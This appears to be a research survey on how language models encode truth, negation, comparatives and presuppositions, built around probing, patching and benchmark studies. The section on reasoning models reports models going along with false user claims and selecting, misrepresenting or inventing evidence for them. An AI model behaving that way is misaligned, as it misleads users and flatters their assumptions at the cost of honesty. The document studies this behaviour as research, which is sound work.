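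Bürger and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 3 8B with statements about six topics, including city locations, chemical symbols and classes of animals. They measured how well each direction separates true statements from false ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score near 0 means that false statements almost always score higher. The AUROC along t_G was 0.98 for affirmative and negated statements together. The AUROC along t_P was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in several Gemma, LLaMA 2 and Mistral models.

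None of the six topics involves comparisons, but the formula also fits the comparison sets if we replace p with w, the variable for "larger" or "smaller". The coefficient of t_P is then τw, which equals s because truth, τ, is s × w. Since s records whether the first number is larger, the polarity-sensitive direction may represent the same thing in comparisons. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to check whether patching along that direction changes which number the model names as larger.

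Later studies suggest that "universal" is too strong a word for truth directions. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models lack a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently, especially under negation. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions change a lot from layer to layer. They appear in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and even a simple instruction to judge correctness changes them. A comparison may involve both recalling facts and reasoning about them, so a probe at the layer that works best for city locations could easily miss the truth direction for comparisons.

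The failure on negated sentences also appears in a newer and smaller model. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used affirmative sentences to find a truth axis in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it ranked false negated statements above true ones about 92% of the time. A general direction, the average of the affirmative and negated truth directions, reached 0.954 on negated statements. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, which makes t_P about 1.6 times as long as t_G if t_P and t_G are at right angles.

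This paper also proposes a "relational law" about how a model's components contribute to an existing truth axis. Attention tends to push true and false sentences further apart along the axis, while the MLPs tend to push them back together. The law is "relational" because each contribution depends on the axis used to measure it, not because it describes relations between things, such as "longer than".

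The evidence for the law is moderate at best. Vicidomini, an independent researcher working alone, tested 14 models with under 4 billion parameters on one dataset of recalled facts. The pattern was fairly consistent, except in a model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Removing the part of the MLPs' output along the axis made truth easier to read in 17 of 18 tests, but by only 0.014 AUROC on average. Vicidomini leaves open whether the findings extend to statements whose truth a model has to compute, such as sums, a group that also includes comparisons of numbers.

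### Probes that need no labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a truth direction without being told which statements are true. It starts from pairs of statements with opposite truth values, and trains a probe p to give each statement a score between 0 and 1. For statements x⁺ and x⁻, it tries to minimize

[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is smallest when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving every statement 0.5. The formula isn't specific to truth, so any other feature that differs within each pair will also satisfy it. The word "larger" or "smaller" is one such feature, so researchers first subtract each set's average hidden state to remove it.

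Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on pairs like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "Sixty-one is smaller than fifty-four". This works only because they left out equal numbers. "Sixty-one is larger than sixty-one" and "Sixty-one is smaller than sixty-one" are both false, so an ideal probe would give both a score of 0. The CCS loss would then be 1, compared with 0.25 if the probe gave both a score of 0.5, so training would push the probe away from the right answer. Pairing "larger" with "not larger" solves this, because exactly one of the two is true even when the numbers are equal.

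Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS to check whether a probe's scores stay consistent under negation. They add "Yes" or "No" to a statement and to its opposite, which gives four inputs. For rivers, the scores might look like this:

| Input | Consistent scores | Contradictory scores |
|---|---|---|
| "The Danube is longer than the Rhine. Yes" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
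| "The Danube is longer than the Rhine. No" | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "The Danube is not longer than the Rhine. Yes" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "The Danube is not longer than the Rhine. No" | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Their Contradiction Index multiplies the two "Yes" scores, multiplies the two "No" scores, and adds the two products. The index is 0.18 for the consistent scores and 0.74 for the contradictory ones, where the probe accepts both the statement and its negation.

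A second measure, Polar Consistency, compares the probe's score for "Yes" to the statement with its score for "No" to the negation, and its score for "No" to the statement with its score for "Yes" to the negation. It squares the two differences, averages them, and makes the result negative if the probe prefers the statement with one suffix and its negation with the other. This measure is 0 for the consistent scores above, but also for a probe that gives everything 0.5, so it means little by itself.

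Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They tested harmful and harmless claims, mainly about social groups, rather than comparisons of quantities. They also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made the scores worse in models whose hidden states separated harmful from harmless claims well, which suggests the probe had been relying on the meaning of "not" and not just on the presence of an extra word. The scores didn't get worse in models without a clear separation. The same control would be useful for comparisons such as "not longer than".

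### What happens when the prompt denies a premise

A probe can also show whether a model accounts for a denial earlier in the prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a premise and then a hypothesis. In one example, the prompt says a picture shows four children playing in some water, and calls that description either correct or incorrect. The hypothesis is that the children are wet.

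The researchers considered two ways in which a model might treat the denied premise. It might take the prompt's word for it, in which case the hypothesis should become no more likely than it was without the premise. Alternatively, it might rely on its own view of the premise, in which case "correct" and "incorrect" should make no difference. They gave each expectation an error score. Suppose a probe gives the hypothesis 0.5 without any premise, 0.8 after an affirmed premise and 0.6 after a denied one. The affirmed premise raised the score by 0.3, and the researchers express errors as multiples of that effect:

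- **Taking the prompt's word:** (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.3 ≈ 0.33
- **Relying on its own view:** |0.6 − 0.8| / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

In this example, the probe's output comes closer to matching the claim in the prompt, but doesn't fully match it. The two errors can't both be 0 if the affirmed premise has any effect.

Schouten and colleagues found that the probes generally responded to premises, but often also responded to irrelevant ones. The kinds of error varied with the layer, the model and the dataset. When the researchers moved a premise's hidden state along the probe's direction, the score of the hypothesis changed too, so the direction seems to play some part in how the model draws inferences. (Whether such a score deserves the name "belief" is a separate question.)

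Comparisons would make this test more precise, because their logic determines how a denial should change the scores. After "The statement 'Alice is older than Beth' is incorrect", the score for "Beth is younger than Alice" should fall to nearly 0, because it means the same thing as the denied statement. The score for "Beth is older than Alice" should rise, but not to 1, because they could be the same age. With pictures of children, a denial may leave the hypothesis open, so the right score is harder to determine.

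### How "not" reaches the answer

None of these probes shows how a model combines "not" with the words it negates. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about this, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The suppression hypothesis is that the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. The construction hypothesis is that it builds a representation of "not an amphibian" and uses it to raise the scores of suitable animals, such as mammals.

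One study tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on 648 negated prompts, each paired with an affirmative version. An answer counted as correct if the model gave a suitable word, such as "dog", a higher score than an unsuitable one, such as "frog". The models were usually right on affirmative prompts, but their accuracy on negated ones was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding "not" still moved the scores in the right direction in over 95% of cases, but not always far enough to change the answer.

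Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. They switched this attention off from a chosen layer onward by letting the final token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no useful information.

| Model | Affirmative prompts correct | Negated prompts correct | Negated prompts correct with late attention off |
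|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 68.7% |

These gains are substantial but probably slightly overstated, because for each model the researchers report the starting layer that worked best on the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong with late attention switched off. The results show that late attention interferes with negation, but not that the rest of the model handles negation well.

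When Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer correctly, early attention carries information about "not" to the negated phrase, where a probe can detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention in the middle layers, around layer 14 in Llama, then carries information about the whole negated phrase to the end of the prompt. Switching off those layers made the answers worse.

Zhou and colleagues interpreted the middle layers by converting their attention output directly into scores for words. The output promoted "solid" when the prompt said "not gas", and "inland" when it said "not located near the ocean". Using another language model to check the words, they found top-scoring words related to the negated phrase in over 80% of examples, but suppressed words related to the original concept in only about 30%. They conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

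The causal evidence that these layers matter is good, but the comparison between 80% and 30% is less convincing. Many more words are compatible with "not in Asia" than are closely related to "Asia", so a search for promoted words has more chances to find a match for "not in Asia". The manual analysis of the later MLPs was also small, finding features that promoted the negated concept in eight of 20 examples.

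The study didn't include comparisons, but its two hypotheses lead to different predictions about "not longer than". If the model suppresses "longer", both "shorter" and "equally long" would remain available, which is the right meaning. If it constructs a new meaning for the negated phrase, it might produce "shorter" instead, much as it produced "solid" from "not gas" although liquids aren't gases either. Such a model would make almost no mistakes about real rivers, but if a prompt said that two canals were both 80 km long, it would wrongly reject "The first canal is not longer than the second."

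## What do presupposition tests reveal about comparisons?

Some comparatives presuppose something in addition to ranking two things. "Carol is a better linguist than Barbara" ranks the two women and presupposes that Barbara is a linguist. "Carol is not a better linguist than Barbara" denies the ranking but still conveys that Barbara is a linguist, and so does the question "Is Carol a better linguist than Barbara?" To understand the negated sentence, a model has to apply the negation to the ranking while keeping the presupposition.

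The presupposition comes from the noun, not the adjective. "The Danube is a longer river than the Rhine" presupposes that the Rhine is a river, but not that it is long. "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" has no noun after the adjective, so it doesn't presuppose that either is a river. The presupposition can also come from a verb, as in "Carol sang better than Barbara", which presupposes that Barbara sang.

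### Why "and" fails under negation

Treating the sentence about Carol as two claims joined by "and" fails for the same reason it did for "John knows that Bob ran". If Barbara were a dentist, this analysis would make "Carol is not a better linguist than Barbara" true, but most people would object that Barbara isn't a linguist.

The system Mikami and colleagues built for Japanese comparatives avoids this by keeping the two claims as a pair. It negates the ranking first and then joins the claims with "and", which gives "Carol isn't better, and Barbara is a linguist".

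A model could do something similar with two directions in its hidden states, one for the ranking and one for Barbara's profession. The word "not" would reverse the state along the ranking direction and leave it unchanged along the profession direction. A single true-or-false score for the whole sentence wouldn't be enough, because a low score wouldn't show which of the two claims was false.

This is also a problem for contrast-consistent search, which assumes that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. If Barbara is a dentist, then on many accounts of presupposition neither sentence about her is true. So pairing "better" with "not better" solves the problem of ties, but it works only when the presupposition holds.

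### Two Japanese words for "than"

Japanese has comparatives that presuppose the adjective itself. Both of these sentences translate as "Taro is heavier than Jiro":

- *Taro-wa Jiro yori omoi* leaves open whether Jiro is heavy.
- *Taro-wa Jiro izyoo-ni omoi* presupposes that Jiro is heavy.

The constructions *to onaji kurai* ("Taro is as heavy as Jiro") and *hodo … nai* ("Taro is not as heavy as Jiro") also carry this presupposition. The English "not as short as" has a similar effect.

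For the *izyoo-ni* sentence, Mikami and colleagues write the pair as

⟨∃d [heavy(Taro, d) ∧ ¬heavy(Jiro, d)], heavy(Jiro, θ)⟩,

where θ is the standard for counting as heavy. The first part is the usual A-not-A formula. Negation applies to that part alone, so Jiro stays heavy.

The affirmative sentence also implies that Taro is heavy, since he is heavier than someone who is heavy. But this is an ordinary entailment, which disappears under negation. If Taro isn't heavier than Jiro, he could be almost as heavy or very light. So only "Jiro is heavy" should survive negation, even though "Taro is heavy" differs from it by just a name. This makes the two hypotheses a good test, because matching words alone gives a model no basis for treating them differently.

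### What each encoding predicts

Suppose a prompt contains only the *izyoo-ni* sentence or its negation, and the model has to answer whether each man is heavy. The answer it should give depends on what it has stored.

| What the model holds | Jiro is heavy, after the affirmative | Jiro is heavy, after the negation | Taro is heavy, after the affirmative | Taro is heavy, after the negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
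| Only the comparison, as values or roles | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Two plain claims: "Taro is heavy" and "Jiro is not heavy" | no | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Comparison and presupposition joined by "and" | yes | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Comparison and presupposition kept apart | yes | yes | yes | unknown |

The last row gives the correct answers. The plain-claims row assumes the ordinary standard for "heavy". Its most striking error is the answer that Jiro isn't heavy, since the sentence presupposes that he is. With *yori*, all four correct answers are "unknown", but a model that represents the two plain claims should still give the answers in the plain-claims row.

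The models tend to infer "Taro is heavy" from a sentence with *yori*, which fits the plain-claims row, but word overlap would explain it equally well. Asking them whether Jiro is heavy would help distinguish the two explanations, since they should answer "no" under the plain-claims explanation and "yes" if they rely on word overlap.

The table has a single row for values and roles because these answers can't distinguish them. A model that stores values could record the presupposition by placing Jiro above the standard, for example with Taro at 3, Jiro at 2 and the standard at 1. A model that stores roles could add a separate note that Jiro is heavy. Both would answer correctly. Presupposition tests can therefore show whether a model keeps the two kinds of content separate, but not whether it encodes the comparison itself in two parts or as a relation.

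### What people infer

The correct answers in such a table come from linguistic theory, and people don't always follow it. For *NOPE*, Parrish, Schuster and colleagues (2021) searched a large corpus of American English and collected sentences with ten kinds of presupposition trigger, which are words or constructions that introduce a presupposition. One of the comparatives says that something is a bigger problem than the chairman's claim, which presupposes that the claim is a problem. The researchers wrote a negated version of each sentence. Five people rated how likely the presupposition was to be true, and the researchers converted the ratings into three labels equivalent to "yes", "no" and "unknown".

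For comparatives, the majority label stayed the same under negation in 76.1% of cases. In 5.4%, people inferred the presupposition from the original sentence but not from its negation, which is what we would expect if the presupposition were an ordinary entailment. Surprisingly, in 17.4% of cases people inferred the presupposition only from the negated sentence.

One of the original sentences says that ecosystem type is a stronger predictor than sequence quality. People didn't conclude from this that sequence quality is a predictor, presumably because a weaker predictor may be no predictor. Negating the sentence makes that conclusion more natural, because it then means that sequence quality is at least as strong a predictor as ecosystem type. So a model that changes its label under negation may be interpreting the sentence as people do, and a fair test needs human judgments for each item.

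Parrish and colleagues also tested two language models of the time, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, on all ten triggers together. When people inferred the presupposition from both the original sentence and its negated version, the models labelled about 90% of the sentences correctly. When people inferred it only from the original, the models labelled about 32% of the negated versions correctly. The models may have learned that presuppositions usually survive negation, or they may have given too little weight to "not". Either would produce high scores on a test in which the presupposition always survives.

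### PROPRES and the missing comparative results

The most systematic early test of comparative presuppositions is by Asami and Sugawara (2023), in *PROPRES*. They built 12,000 pairs of sentences from templates, using six kinds of trigger. A typical comparative item has the premise "The assistant split the log better than the girl" and the hypothesis "The girl split the log". Each trigger appears in five environments:

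- **Plain affirmative:** The assistant split the log better than the girl.
- **Negation:** The assistant did not split the log better than the girl.
- **Question:** Did the assistant split the log better than the girl?
- **Conditional:** If the assistant had split the log better than the girl, …
- **Modal:** The assistant might split the log better than the girl.

Half of the pairs are controls, in which the hypothesis repeats or denies the premise's main claim. For example, "The assistant did not split the log better than the girl" contradicts "The assistant split the log better than the girl". The controls test whether a model answers "yes" whenever the sentences share words, or labels a pair a contradiction whenever it contains "not".

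People accepted the comparative presupposition at an average rate of 93.4% under negation, questions and conditionals, but at 57.4% under modals. Asami and Sugawara take this as evidence that the environment affects how well a presupposition survives. The wording may also have lowered the rate under modals, since "The assistant might split the log better than the girl" can describe a contest that hasn't happened yet, in which case the girl hasn't split anything. The comparative items also had far fewer human labels than most of the others, about nine per pair compared with an average of about 57 across the main evaluation.

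The best model was DeBERTa, a text classifier trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. But on the plain affirmative comparatives, it was right 14.5% of the time, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. It regularly failed to conclude "the boy read the letter" from "the girl read the letter better than the boy".

Asami and Sugawara therefore excluded DeBERTa's results for comparatives in the other environments. This was reasonable, because if a model misses the presupposition in a plain sentence, its answer of "unknown" after a negated sentence may have nothing to do with the negation. They also excluded its results for questions and modals with every trigger, because it did badly on the controls. With modals, it tended to accept affirmative hypotheses and call negative ones contradictions, although "might" justifies neither answer.

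DeBERTa's other results don't suggest that it struggled only with comparatives. In negated sentences with adverbs like "seriously", such as "The man did not hurt others seriously", people inferred the presupposition (here, that he had hurt others) in 58.3% of cases, and DeBERTa did so in 8.5%. With "again", DeBERTa inferred the presupposition more often than people did, at 95% compared with 75.8%. PROPRES provides useful human data on comparatives, but almost no evidence about how a model handles their presuppositions in negated sentences.

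### Newer models

GPT-4o also did very badly on comparative presuppositions in 2025. In one published example, the premise used *izyoo-ni* to say that Taro is an earlier riser than Hanako, and the hypothesis was that Hanako is an early riser. GPT-4o answered "unknown". This is consistent with a model that stores only the comparison, but not with one that stores the claim "Hanako is not an early riser". However, GPT-4o may have treated *izyoo-ni* as a synonym for *yori*, in which case the error would reflect a gap in its Japanese rather than how it stores comparisons.

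Showing GPT-4o a solved example hardly helped. In their larger test, Mikami and colleagues gave it a solved problem from the same template, with at least one name or adjective changed. Its accuracy was 4.9% on a set of presupposition problems chosen because it kept getting them wrong. When they instead gave it a worked example with logical formulas and told it to write formulas for the new sentences before answering, accuracy rose to only 23.0%. The researchers' own logical system handled the published example correctly, but they had written the presupposition into its dictionary. Its success therefore shows that the pair analysis works, but not that a system can learn it from text.

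These results probably understate what models can represent, because models also struggle with the labelling task itself. In *There is No Spoon*, Wörgötter, Lai and Schuster tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on sentences that presuppose something exists, such as "All unicorns hit the ball", which presupposes that there are unicorns, at least in the story. Before the main test, they checked whether the models could label simple controls, and the chat versions often couldn't. Given "The unicorns might hit the ball", the models tended to label "The unicorns did not hit the ball" a contradiction, although the right label is "neither".

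| Accuracy on the controls | Conditional | Modal | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version without examples | 1.25% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on inference labels | 100% | 95.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat version without examples | 32.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, trained on inference labels | 100% | 96.8% | 67.1% |

The trained versions also gave more systematic answers about existence, although the training data contained no examples of this kind of presupposition. Wörgötter and colleagues conclude that the models were already sensitive to it and that training on the labelling task revealed that sensitivity. This is plausible, but the training could also have taught the models more general habits of inference.

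None of these items was comparative. The researchers left out negation because a sentence like "All unicorns did not hit the ball" can mean either that none did or that only some did, which would make a wrong label hard to interpret. Comparatives with two named people avoid this ambiguity, so a version of the study with sentences like the one about Carol and Barbara could include negation.

### Why is the Rhine longer than the Danube?

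Loaded questions test whether a model corrects a false comparison when the question takes it for granted. "Why is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" presupposes that the Rhine is longer, which is false. A model that can use its stored information about the two rivers should point out that the Danube is longer. If it describes the Rhine's route through Europe instead, it has answered as if the comparison were true, even though it might reject the same claim if asked directly.

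The wording matters because it can affect whether a model compares the values. A model can't reliably answer "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" without comparing the lengths, but it needs only some facts about the Rhine to give a plausible answer to "Why is the Rhine longer?" It could therefore accept the false premise that the Rhine is longer because it never compared the two lengths, even if it represents both correctly.

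A good test would ask each model three things in separate conversations:

1. **Which is longer, the Rhine or the Danube?** This checks whether the model can make the comparison.
2. **Why is the Rhine longer than the Danube?** The model should reject the premise.
3. **Why is the Danube longer than the Rhine?** The model should accept the premise. Without this question, a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

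*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,104 loaded questions in German. Each question falsely presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the right-wing AfD resented that its leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at a conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers gave each question to each model three times and classified the answers by hand.

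| Model | Rejected the false premise | Accepted it | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.08% | 9.96% | 5.96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.55% | 50.03% | 34.42% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.44% | 91.51% | 6.05% |

GPT-4o rejected 94% of unlikely scenarios, such as a politician singing karaoke, but only 74% of likely ones, such as a politician giving a speech. When the premise was under a modal instead of in a simple question, Llama's rejection rate fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

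The seven trigger types include verbs like "regret" and "stop" and clauses with "after", but no comparatives. The study is also a limited test of whether models use what they know, because Sieker and colleagues didn't ask the models separately whether the events had happened. A small model may have accepted a premise because it didn't know which party the politician belonged to. All the premises were also false, so we can't tell from the rejection rates whether GPT-4o would have rejected true ones as well.

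### Does reasoning help?

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They used about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each claim into five requests. They use "presupposition" more loosely than linguists do, to mean how strongly the user assumes that the claim is true. With the rivers, the requests would run roughly like this:

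1. Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?
2. I think the Rhine is longer than the Danube. Is that right?
3. What evidence shows that the Rhine is longer than the Danube?
4. Write an article about why the Rhine is longer than the Danube.
5. Write a report proving that the Rhine is longer than the Danube, and cite authoritative sources.

Another language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or staying neutral. Its labels matched human annotators' labels well. The following results, from December 2025, are averages over all five kinds of request.

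| Model | False claims, reasoning off or minimal | False claims, reasoning on | True claims, reasoning off or minimal | True claims, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
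| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model challenge false claims, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of them. With the most forceful requests, the failure rate was 37% to 70%. The two Qwen models also became less accurate on true claims, so part of their improvement on false ones may come from disagreeing more often in general.

The effect of wording is the best evidence here that models don't always use facts they have learned. All five requests concern the same claim, so a model that hadn't learned the fact should do about equally badly on each. But models agreed with false claims more often as the user assumed more. The results for the strongest requests are harder to interpret because the user asks for a one-sided article. A model may write one because it was told to, as a person might when preparing for a debate.

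Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still supported the claim in its answer. In 43%, it selected or misrepresented evidence to favour the claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for a written piece. The written reasoning is also output, so it may not match what the hidden states contain.

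The 13,000 claims probably include some comparisons, but the study breaks down its results by truth, strength of the assumption and source, not by whether a claim is comparative. The results suggest that models will sometimes accept the false premise in "Why is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", but they don't show how often models accept questions of that kind. Comparisons would suit this method well, because swapping the two rivers makes the false premise true while using the same words.

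### Looking for presuppositions in hidden states

All of these studies test models' answers. None reads presupposed content from hidden states, although Wörgötter and colleagues call their labelling task "probing". A test with hidden states could show whether a model that answers "unknown" does not represent the presupposition, or represents it but does not use it.

For "Carol is a better linguist than Barbara", such a test would need two probes. A researcher could train one on simple statements about people's jobs to detect whether someone is a linguist, and another on ordinary comparisons to detect who ranks higher, then apply both to the sentence and its negation, at the word "Barbara" or later. If the model represents the job and the ranking separately, negation should change the ranking score but not the job score. If it joins them with "and", the job score should fall too.

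The job probe could succeed just by detecting the word "linguist". A sentence like "Carol, a linguist, is taller than Barbara" would test for this, because it contains the same word without implying anything about Barbara's job. The Japanese pair is a better control, since *yori* and *izyoo-ni* can appear in otherwise identical sentences. For that pair, the researcher would have to read the hidden state at the final adjective, because the model processes Jiro's name before it reaches "than" or "heavy".

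Patching could then show whether the model uses what the probes find. Changing the state along the ranking direction should alter the answer to "Who is the better linguist?" but not to "Is Barbara a linguist?" Changing it along the job direction should affect the answer about Barbara's job, and might also affect the answer about ranking, since asking who is the better linguist makes little sense if Barbara is a dentist.

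For the loaded question about the rivers, the researcher would look in the hidden states for the two lengths and for a completed comparison. If the lengths are there but the comparison isn't, the model probably never checked the premise. If the hidden states represent the Danube as longer but the answer still explains why the Rhine is longer, the problem lies between the comparison and the answer. Patching in a comparison from the direct question "Which is longer?" would help to tell the two cases apart, because it should make the model object to the premise in the first case but may have little effect in the second.

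## How is agreement between internal states and answers measured?

Suppose a model's hidden states represent the Danube as the longer river, but the model answers that the Rhine is longer. There are at least five ways to measure how common such cases are. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model, partly because two of them don't involve hidden states.

### Comparing answers with answers

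The easiest check requires no access to the model's insides. A researcher asks for the length of each river in separate conversations, then asks which river is longer. Elicited-value consistency is the share of comparisons that fit the lengths:

E = (pairs where the model names the river to which it gave the greater length) / (all pairs)

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "internal consistency" to mean agreement between a model's comparisons and the numerical values it gives, although both are outputs. They tested ten properties, including river length and stadium capacity. They asked the model to compare each pair using six wordings, each in both orders, for a total of 12 prompts. Three of the wordings asked for the higher value and three for the lower. To get the values, they tried three wordings and kept the number the model gave most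 confidently.

E does not measure whether answers are correct. If a model puts the Danube at 900 km and the Rhine at 1,230 km, then answers "the Rhine" when asked which is longer, its answer counts as consistent even though it is wrong. The measure also assumes that the model's values are stable. If a model gives the Danube's length as 2,850 km in one conversation and 1,100 km in the next, E will get worse even if the model always answers by comparing the lengths it retrieves. One could keep only the pairs whose order is the same across several value prompts, but this would remove many of the hardest pairs.

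Order-swap consistency requires only the comparison, asked twice with the rivers in opposite orders:

O = (pairs where the model names the same river in both orders) / (all pairs)

With yes-or-no questions, a consistent model has to change its answer. If it says "yes" to "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", it should say "no" when the rivers change places. (Two "no" answers are also consistent, since they fit a tie.)

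When the model names a different river in each order, exactly one of its two answers is right, assuming there are no ties. If r is the accuracy on the consistent pairs, then

accuracy = O × r + (1 − O)/2.

A model with O = 0.6 and r = 0.95 has an accuracy of only 77%, even though it is nearly always right when the order of the rivers doesn't change its answer. O also distinguishes guessing from position bias. Random guessing and always naming the second river both give 50% accuracy, but O is about 0.5 for guessing and 0 for always naming the second river. But a high O isn't necessarily good, because a model that always picks the more famous river has O = 1.

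### Comparing answers with hidden states

The probe–answer gap is the most common measure that uses hidden states:

G = (accuracy of the probe) − (accuracy of the answers)

Item-by-item agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match, whether or not they are right:

M = (pairs where the probe and the answer pick the same river) / (all pairs)

Let b be the number of pairs that only the probe gets right, c the number that only the answer gets right, and n the total. Then

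G = (b − c)/n and M = 1 − (b + c)/n.

The gap subtracts one kind of disagreement from the other, so the two can cancel out. Here are results that a researcher might get from 100 pairs of rivers:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Probe wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The probe and the answers are both 80% accurate, so G is 0, but they pick different rivers in 30 of the 100 pairs. Their 70% agreement is barely above the 68% (0.8² + 0.2²) we would expect if their errors were independent, so a G of 0 doesn't show that the model's answers match its internal states.

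Suppose a second model's probe scores 90%, its answers score 80%, and the probe is right on every pair the answers get right. This model has a gap of 10 points, but its M is 90%. Its answers match its probe much more often than in the model without a gap.

The model may have memorized the 15 pairs for which only the answer is right, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and a probe for length would miss this. For the five pairs where both the answer and the probe are wrong, the model may represent a false length. The probe would then have read the model's state correctly, although the table counts its reading as an error.

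High agreement can be misleading when one verdict dominates. If the probe and the answers each pick the first river 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of pairs. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, found a case of this when they compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a question. One method adds the option "none of the above" and treats choosing it as a sign of ignorance. When the researchers shuffled the other options, this method gave the same verdict about Mistral 7B on 93% of academic questions. To look at the rarer verdict alone, they used

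|R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|,

where R₁ and R₂ are the questions that the method marks as unknown before and after the shuffle. This was only 25%. The same ratio for the errors in the river table is 5/35, or about 14%.

Zhao and colleagues also found that different methods can give conflicting results for the same model. The "none of the above" method and a method that uses Mistral's stated confidence agreed on 54% of the academic questions, but on only 7% of questions about everyday scenarios. A claim that a model "knows" something its answers don't reflect should therefore state which method was used.

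Even a genuine match between probe and answer might have a common cause, such as fame. Causal agreement tests for this by changing the hidden state:

C = (interventions after which the model gives the predicted answer) / (all interventions)

Interchange intervention accuracy, the measure from the experiments on pairs of numbers, is one version of C. The test should include interventions that shouldn't change the answer. For example, raising the Rhine's represented length to 2,000 km shouldn't change which river the model names, but raising it to 3,500 km should. If the test included only interventions predicted to change the answer, an edit that reverses answers regardless of length would score 100%.

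| Measure | What it compares | Does it use hidden states? | Does it require the true answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited-value consistency | Comparative answers with separately stated values | No | No |
| Order-swap consistency | Answers to the same pair in both orders | No | No |
| Probe–answer gap | The probe's accuracy with the answers' accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Item-by-item agreement | The probe's choice with the answer, pair by pair | Yes | Only to train the probe |
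| Causal agreement | The answer after an intervention with the predicted answer | Yes, and it changes them | No, though finding what to change may |

### What can produce a false gap

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a model's can be unfair, because the probe is trained on the task and the model is often only asked a question. Yuchi and colleagues trained their probes on labelled pairs of numbers, but the models had to answer after seeing a single solved example. Training the models on the task as well eliminated more than four-fifths of their wrong answers, though it is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from knowledge they already had. A fair comparison would give the probe and the model the same training examples and test both on items, such as rivers, that appear in none of those examples. It also helps to retrain the probe with shuffled labels, which should reduce its accuracy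 to chance.

A probe that subtracts one stored length from the other may be making a comparison that the model never made. If the probe's result disagrees with the model's answer, the model may not have compared the lengths, or it may have compared them but failed to use the result in its answer. Only an intervention on the supposed result can distinguish these two explanations.

Position bias can also produce a gap. Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whatever the values. For Mistral this meant 50% accuracy, against 96% for the probe. Asking in both orders reveals the bias, and the scores behind the answers may allow a researcher to remove it. Let m be the score for "Danube" minus the score for "Rhine", and suppose that it consists of a real preference q plus a bonus k for whichever river comes first. Then

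m = q + k when the Danube comes first, and m = q − k when the Rhine does.

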